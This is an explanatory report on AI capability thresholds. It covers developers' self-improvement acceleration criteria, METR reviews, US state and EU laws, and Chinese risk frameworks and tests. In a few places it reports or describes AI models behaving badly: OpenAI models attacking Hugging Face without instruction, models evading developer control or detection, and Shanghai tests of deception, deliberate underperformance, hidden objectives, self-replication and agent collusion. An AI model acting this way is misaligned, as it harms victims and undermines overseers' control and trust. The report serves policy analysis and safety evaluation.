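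These thresholds don't compare a model with a human expert. A model that writes excellent code but cannot choose a worthwhile experiment counts only to the extent that it speeds up research, so nobody has to decide whether it could do a researcher's job. However, pace describes a company or a whole field rather than a single model, and a change in pace becomes visible only after the faster research has produced new models.

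### How the developers define acceleration

In March 2025 Anthropic described its upper level for AI research as "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has compared progress with what the company would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to research.

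| | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI: Critical, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Double | Double | Five times |
| Baseline | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | That rate, and also the fastest rate seen without them over at least three model generations | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| How long it must last | Not stated | Not stated | "Several months" |
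| Role of AI | Automation plausibly explains a substantial part | The same | The model causes the improvement |
| Can a forecast suffice? | Yes | Yes | No |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has an acceleration level as well as an automation level. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has sped up progress substantially compared with historical rates. The framework gives no figure for "substantially".

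In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of AI progress, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective computation grows ninefold. At double the rate, two such years of progress fit into one, and effective computation grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

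### OpenAI's fivefold acceleration in weeks

OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of one fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024. A generation therefore took 20 weeks in 2024, close to the gap between the releases of o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025.

If "several months" means six, OpenAI would need 26 weeks to confirm the acceleration. At four weeks per generation, models would improve by 6.5 generations in that time, which would have taken 130 weeks, or two and a half years, at the 2024 rate. If three months were enough, the improvement would equal a year and a quarter of progress at the 2024 rate.

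*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the May 2026 critique that proposed a halt based on time horizons, estimates that roughly three years of progress would occur before the threshold takes effect. This is slightly high, since six months at five times the old pace would produce two and a half years of progress. The calculation also assumes that the pace jumps to five times immediately. If it instead rises steadily from one to five times over a year, it averages three times, so three years of progress accumulate before the six months begin, and the total is five and a half years. On the same path, the pace would double after three months, when only about four and a half months of progress had accumulated.

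Any delay in noticing the acceleration adds to this. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it occurred. The critique is therefore right that the fivefold indicator takes effect late, and the critique's estimate of the delay is probably too low.

OpenAI can answer that the fivefold acceleration is its lagging indicator. The leading indicator, the "superhuman research-scientist agent", is enough by itself to make a model Critical. The critique dismisses the leading indicator too quickly, on the grounds that a model that already surpasses the best researchers leaves no time to act. Experiments need computing power, and a superhuman agent without enough of it might at first only double the pace of progress. OpenAI could then halt development well before a fivefold acceleration, with no waiting period.

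But the framework does not define "superhuman", and the word is hard to apply because models' abilities are uneven. A model might design better experiments than anyone at OpenAI and still misjudge which results to trust. The leading indicator could solve the timing problem, but using it would mean relying more on OpenAI's own judgement.

This makes the critique's complaint about self-certification more serious. According to the critique, the GPT-5.5 system card shows that outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, but nobody outside OpenAI assessed self-improvement. Independent assessment of such a threshold is possible. METR carried one out at Anthropic later that year, though it needed extensive access to confidential data.

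The critique also argues that a fivefold acceleration might be within measurement error. It cites an estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about three, so a fivefold change should be visible on that measure, although progress from later stages of training is harder to measure. A twofold change could easily be missed. A lower multiple gives an earlier warning but more false alarms, which is the best reason for OpenAI to require a large, sustained acceleration.

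### Computing power, staff or AI

Progress can also speed up because a company buys more computers or hires more people. In Anthropic's example, a company could make 81-fold progress in a year without any AI system doing research, by increasing its computation 27-fold while its algorithms improved at the usual threefold rate. Anthropic therefore considers the cause of the progress as well as its speed.

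Its July 2026 revision addressed a different case, in which AI keeps progress steady when other factors would otherwise slow it. The rates below are invented, and 1 is the ordinary past pace.

| Invented case | Pace expected without AI | Fastest past pace | Actual pace | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 1 | 2 | Met | Met |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Arguably met | Not met |
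| New data centres double the pace | 2 | 1 | 2 | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic reasoned that in the second case progress might continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The July wording also requires that further acceleration seem likely, whereas the April wording required only that the trend "could lead" to it. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

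Nobody can observe the pace expected without AI, and the policy's conditions on it do not fit together well. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.4 times the old rate. The actual pace is only about 1.4 times that, not double, so the comparison fails if read literally. Yet the separate condition on causes is met, because it requires only that AI explain a substantial part of the doubling. The 60% case would count only if Anthropic treated "the rate we'd expect" as a continuation of the old trend.

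### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from other causes, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

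METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold already looked crossed.

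Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies more on an index that combines benchmark scores, and the result depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that much harder to argue. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay refitted the data with a jump followed by a steeper trend and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

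A more fundamental objection is that coding agents may not have caused the speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out that OpenAI's models also began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training methods a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributed the acceleration it found across the field to reasoning models.

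This objection shows that a doubling alone is poor evidence of automation. It is less effective against METR's conclusion, which drew on internal data and interviews as well as the trend. Anthropic itself attributes most of the 2025 acceleration to causes other than automation, so the disagreement is about what has sustained the faster pace since then. Much of the evidence that could settle it is redacted.

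Anthropic resolved the matter by using the part of its wording that allows forecasts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's share prospectus changed. At the start of November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

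The two statements are compatible, but they make it less clear which duties apply. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic had named no such model, so that duty arguably did not yet apply, even though the company had met the threshold. Acting on a forecast avoids the delay of OpenAI's lagging indicator, but Anthropic did not disclose how much acceleration it expected or when.

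### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a new kind of evidence about the pace of AI progress. Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of the company's models, partly to promote it as a shared measure for safety limits. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

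OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to mid-November, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years.

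The earlier period was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the default explanation should be that OpenAI fixed its stalled pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power in quick succession. If so, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. Over the whole four years, loss fell by about 0.047 a year, and the recent rate is only about 3.3 times that.

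The measurement is also in doubt because, Mowshowitz reports, the test set was small and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and thereby inflated the ratio.

OpenAI's fivefold threshold counts generational improvements, which may not show up in loss at all, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss that lasted nine months does not necessarily meet it. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. OpenAI chose o3 to illustrate a new generation, so loss is a poor way to count generations.

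Loss can also improve faster than measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR tentatively attributed the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

The data are somewhat more relevant to the kind of threshold Anthropic uses, because its example of doubling relies on computation and algorithms, and pretraining loss reflects both. But the threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", and OpenAI's loss doesn't measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

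A change in loss cannot meet either company's threshold without evidence that AI caused it, and gw's explanation does not require AI to have contributed. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, one level below Critical, five days before it released the data. The loss figures alone do not contradict that rating, but they are a good reason to investigate how much OpenAI's agents contributed to the new models.

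## Expert-level and non-expert in statutes

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic AI risk partly by whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, but none of them defines "expert". This matters less than it might, because computation and revenue determine which companies have duties. The phrase describes a risk those companies must assess. The companies then write their own capability thresholds and can change them if they publish the change and a reason for it.

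### Coverage and capability wording

| Instrument | What brings a developer or model under it | Wording about people or capability | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, as an interim test | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons | Helps define the models the order was about |
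| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | No expert; leaves out information accessible "by an ordinary person" | Limits the harms a developer must guard against |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue over $500 million for the main duties | "expert-level assistance" with weapons; cyberattacks and crimes with "no meaningful human oversight" | Defines the risk to assess and report |
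| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | None; compares a model with the most advanced models | Decides which models the strictest duties cover |
| EU code of practice | The developer's signature | Lowering "barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Describes a risk for which the developer defines tiers |

The three state laws apply as soon as a developer begins a training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer usually knows before training starts whether a run will be that large, and it never has to decide whether its model is expert-level to know whether the laws cover it.

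### From non-experts to expert-level assistance

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order was about "dual-use foundation models". One sign of such a model was the potential to make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. In notes for the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained that the definition also addressed models with safeguards because companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but other people can easily train the refusals away.

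In principle, a comparison with non-experts helped determine which models the order covered, but in practice the interim computation test determined which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. None of the three state laws copied the comparison with non-experts.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Its list of critical harms describes outcomes, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave "precise instructions", and doesn't mention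 novices or experts. The bill does mention "sophisticated levels of expertise", but only to describe the attackers against whom a developer must secure its model.

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

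- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, effective January 2027, on 27 March 2026. The amendment introduced the phrase "expert-level" by replacing the act's original definition of harm with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which repeats that definition almost word for word.

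The second item in the list is narrower than its equivalent in SB 1047, which covered models acting with "limited" human oversight. If a person chose the target of an attack and checked on the model once a day, SB 1047 would probably have applied. Under the newer laws, a developer could argue that the daily check was meaningful oversight.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Under SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack is not by itself a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. It becomes one only if the harm reaches the scale of a catastrophe, if someone is injured or killed after a loss of control or a theft of the model, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models carried out what fits the description of an unsupervised cyberattack when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being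 instructed to. Only the deception condition could plausibly apply to that attack, and it has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception.

### What "expert-level" leaves open

Most developers' biology thresholds specify whom the model helps, whereas "expert-level assistance" describes the helper. The recipient could be a student, a professor or an army, so the phrase covers both novice uplift and expert uplift without distinguishing them. It also doesn't specify which kind of expert sets the standard. A chemistry teacher is an expert compared with most people, but knows much less about weapons than someone who has spent a career studying them.

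Even with a particular expert in mind, expert-level assistance can mean either that an expert would have written the same thing or that the assistance is as useful as having an expert on hand. By 2025, models had outscored virologists on written tests but had made no clear difference to whether novices finished the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Models were therefore arguably giving expert-level assistance in the first sense, but the trial gives little reason to think they were doing so in the second.

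The definition also requires the model to "materially contribute" to the disaster, which reduces the difference because expert-sounding advice that changes nothing does not count. A developer can therefore usefully ask nearly the same question it asks under its own framework, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

The ambiguity would matter most after an attack. Suppose someone used a chatbot while making a chemical weapon that killed 60 people. Whether the chatbot's help was expert-level could determine whether the developer had to report the deaths, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. To avoid reporting, the developer could argue that the advice was competent but not expert-level. Reporting would usually be safer, but the laws give courts no standard for quickly rejecting that argument.

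California's procedure for keeping definitions up to date does not cover this phrase. Each year the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which concern computation and revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt.

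### A specialist's answer that is also in a textbook

The state laws exclude risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model behind chatbots. This exclusion applies even to expert-level answers. For example, if a chatbot answers a question about making a weapon exactly as a specialist would, but largely repeats what is in a textbook, the exclusion applies.

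SB 1047 had a similar exclusion but required the information to be reasonably accessible "by an ordinary person". The difference matters when the source is obscure or the chatbot does more than repeat it. None of these texts gives examples, so the following readings are interpretations.

| What the chatbot does | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
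| Repeats a page of a common textbook | Excluded | Excluded | Probably does not lower barriers much |
| Repeats a passage from an obscure specialist manual | Arguably not excluded, as an ordinary person might never find it | Excluded if the public can get the manual | Depends on how much the difficulty of finding it had held attackers back |
| Uses textbook facts to work out why the user's own experiment failed | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded, as no public source has the answer in similar form | Could lower barriers significantly |

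The last row matters most for current models. Every fact in the answer may be public, but the diagnosis is not, and much of a specialist's value lies in knowing which fact applies. The words "substantially similar form" weigh against any argument by a developer that a diagnosis only rearranges information, because they would have little effect if any rearrangement of public facts qualified.

The 2023 executive order's definition did not exclude public information. It was based on the effect on non-experts, so a chatbot that found and explained the relevant public page could meet it if this made weapons substantially easier for them to make. The European code works similarly.

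The exclusions also differ in how they treat other AI systems. Under SB 1047, the alternative source could be anything except a covered model, so information from a free chatbot trained with less computation might have counted as already available. The newer laws rule out all foundation models as alternative sources, which has much the same effect as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold. They don't settle whether a web page counts as an alternative source if a model wrote it and other people published it.

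OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53, but the framework does not follow the statute's exclusion exactly. The second of its three tiers for weapons includes, as an example, information that would be "difficult for a non-specialist to obtain via open internet or manuals". The passage from the obscure manual could fit this description, although the statute excludes it. OpenAI is free to be stricter than the law. However, the passage may not qualify under the tier's main wording, which compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, because a novice with that access arguably has the manual already.

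A suggestion quoted in *Guide to SB 1047*, an explanation of the bill on the forum LessWrong, took the opposite approach, allowing models to do whatever human experts can already do, such as write computer viruses, but not what experts cannot do, such as design frightening new biological viruses. This rule would be easier to apply than a test of accessibility, but it doesn't address the danger of making a scarce skill available to everyone.

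### The European comparison between models

The EU AI Act compares models with other models, rather than with people, to decide which general-purpose models present systemic risk, its term for the most serious, widespread risks. The test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model itself and amend the threshold.

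A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a way to apply the definition without relying on computation. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method, to combine scores from a diverse set of benchmarks into a measure with only a few dimensions. A regulator could then see which models score highest, but not whether a model helps anyone make a weapon, because a combined score hides uneven abilities.

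A threshold defined by comparison with other models also shifts as those models improve. Suppose the best model of 2026 is just capable enough to enable a novice to make a known weapon, and a small company matches it in 2029 with much less computation. By then the most advanced models are far better, so the small company's model may not count as having high-impact capabilities, although it is as dangerous as the 2026 model was. The computation test might miss it too, which would leave its classification to the Commission. Conversely, the most advanced model in the world would always count, even if it were harmless.

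This is a reasonable way to choose which models deserve attention, since the risks of the newest models are the least familiar, but it would not be a good basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. The EU leaves most decisions about safeguards to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

The code describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Lowering barriers resembles novice uplift and increasing impact resembles expert uplift, but the description does not specify the actors' education or resources.

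### Developers write the thresholds

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The thresholds may have several tiers. The law does not require them to use the phrase "expert-level" or to be low enough to give a useful warning. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill noted that it does not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures.

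The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires slightly more, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same subjects. Illinois uses California's wording and requires the framework starting in January 2028.

The European code is more specific about form. For each of its four main risks, a company that signs must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for each of these risks except manipulation, for which it describes none.

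The rule about an unreached tier has become awkward for OpenAI. Its top tier for cyberattack uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which Astra met in September 2026. Unless OpenAI has added a tier since May, its published framework has no cyberattack tier above the one Astra reached. The rule is valuable because it makes a company think about the next level before a model reaches it.

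When laws let developers set their own thresholds, the developers can also introduce comparisons with experts that the law doesn't make. The state laws mention a model "evading the control" of its developer, without comparing the model to a person. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control covers a model that has broadly the same impact as an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. Its third tier covers a model that exceeds the most expert humans in most complex projects. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's legal framework names "small organizations" as those a second-tier model helps, while the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify whom the model helps.

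The case for delegation is that nobody knows how to write these thresholds well. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years, and a legislature that had copied the 2023 version into law would now be enforcing text that Anthropic has abandoned. California's legislature also had a limited aim. It found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough, so it required large developers to publish them.

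However, a company has a strong interest in where the threshold sits, especially when its next model is close to it. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have limited companies' influence over the threshold. Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but the bill separately banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the protocols said. It also required developers to state the protocols' requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check them. SB 53 omits the ban and mostly requires developers to do what they have published.

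### Changing a published threshold

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty in all three states. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue condition, and trivial for the largest developers.

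Developers can be penalized for breaking their framework, but not for weakening it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws do not require a good justification, a new threshold as protective as the old one, or advance notice. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have crossed the old one, and publish the change at the end of the month. A state attorney general might argue that the old version applied until then, and the texts do not specify which version applies.

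Companies also choose which document serves as their statutory framework. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the language implying that it would pause development. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. OpenAI similarly designated its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 as the document that satisfies California's law, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking a promise that appears only in the more ambitious document therefore probably does not breach the statutory framework.

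All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. This rule covers statements outside the framework that the laws require, so a company could break it by advertising a threshold in a separate document when it had already decided to ignore that threshold. A company that honestly changed its mind and openly published the change would not break the rule.

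Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. This is mostly right for detecting when a company fails to follow its own framework, although the law protects whistleblowers and requires companies to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

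Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, the first state to do so according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, auditors must have access to unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any material deviation, and the developer publishes a redacted copy. An auditor could discover that a company ignored its own threshold in the weeks before a release, but a company that sets a very high threshold can still fully comply.

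In Europe, signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and a developer that does not sign must show another adequate way to comply. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks and to each update, so the office can question a weaker threshold even if the change is not public. OpenAI has also promised to review its framework yearly and to have material changes overseen by a committee of its foundation's board and by the board of its Irish company. These steps make it harder to change a threshold quietly, but OpenAI can still raise one if it can defend the decision.

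### Federal access to models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took a different approach from the states. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a determination while a model is in development, then voluntarily give the government access to it before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

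The order soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. This is compatible with the Congressional Research Service's description, because the Service was describing the order itself and Lawfare was describing what the government did around it.

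The order provides for the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the arrangement works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA compares models with novices, experts or other models, or whether any such test prompted the June withdrawal. Companies may learn more in private, but the public cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

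## Capability thresholds in Chinese frameworks and commitments

Chinese frameworks rarely measure a model's capabilities against those of a novice or an expert. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones according to how close they are to an unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, compares each new model with the strongest models already available. Industry commitments and national guidance mostly list risks and practices without setting a capability level that triggers a duty. All of these instruments are voluntary. DeepSeek published its policy only on 3 December 2026, so there is almost no record yet of how the company applies it.

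### The Beijing statement

In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, the red lines covered autonomous replication and improvement, power seeking, deception, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

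IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* sets red lines for both capabilities and actions. No system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", an ability evaluators can test for before release. But the line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence, and a test can only suggest whether a model will take such actions later. The line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons. This is a form of uplift, but the statement specifies no reference person or baseline.

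### Yellow lines as early warnings

*Towards AI-45° Law*, published in December 2024, takes its title from the idea that safety should advance as fast as capability, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The paper proposes a yellow line to warn developers when a system is approaching a red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. The paper presents the yellow line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's.

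In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, included yellow and red lines in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Developers can deploy a green-zone model as usual but should keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, applies the framework to existing models.

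These consequences resemble those of OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, but OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities. The Shanghai researchers instead treat a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. To judge how close a model is to these lines, they consider where people deploy it, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities make the harm possible. A model that can write working exploits might therefore be in the green zone inside an isolated laboratory and in the yellow zone once anyone can connect it to the internet. This approach reflects danger more realistically, but it makes the lines partly risk thresholds, so a developer cannot determine a model's zone from its test scores alone.

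### The Shanghai tests

The July 2025 report covers 18 models. Thirteen had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. Eight of the 18 came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The table uses the report's summary of its experiments.

| Risk area | What the tests examined | People in the description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; turning a flaw into a working exploit | None | All green |
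| Biology and chemistry | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | "Threat actors" | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or of other models | The person persuaded | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately poor test results | The person deceived | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
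| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing aligned while secretly pursuing another objective | None | All green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines | Supervisors, who are absent | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud | The victims | No zone assigned |

These descriptions mention people as attackers, targets or supervisors, but none sets a level of human skill that a model must match or supply.

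None of the 18 models tested crossed a red line, but they did not include Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI's o3, both available before the laboratory's cut-off date of 10 July. Anthropic had already put Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. The result is therefore decent evidence about the open models of mid-2025 and weaker evidence about the most capable models of the time. It also provides little evidence about late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself.

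The green result for AI research came from a Shanghai test for hidden objectives, whereas the American thresholds concern how much a model speeds up or replaces researchers. A model could therefore pass that test and still double the pace of a company's research.

In biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Laboratory reasoned much as Anthropic had with Opus 4. But Anthropic could add safeguards to its own model, whereas the laboratory was testing other organisations' models and could only report its findings. "Controlled deployment" was no longer possible for the 13 open models because people had already downloaded them. A yellow line can protect against misuse of an open model only if the developer applies it before release.

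The persuasion result also warrants some caution because the tests counted opinion shifts in other models as well as in people. Even so, the laboratory kept testing for a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its framework three months earlier. It reported that safety scores for persuasion, cyber offence and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, updated the tests in five risk areas. For cyberattacks, it added 17 harder scenarios and a method that sets attacking and defending AI systems against each other to find and repair flaws. Harder tests keep a benchmark useful as models improve, but they make scores from the two editions difficult to compare, so a model that scores lower on the 2026 tests is not necessarily further from a yellow line than one that scored higher in 2025.

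### Two comparisons with OpenAI's thresholds

The following table compares the concern behind the Shanghai troubleshooting test with OpenAI's High threshold for biology, and the Beijing red line on self-improvement with OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same risk.

| Element | Shanghai: biology test | OpenAI: High, biology | Beijing: self-improvement | OpenAI: Critical, self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
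| Reference person | "Threat actors", training not stated | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | None | Implied by "superhuman" |
| Task | Complex biological weapon development | Create a known threat | Copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as able | Carry out AI research |
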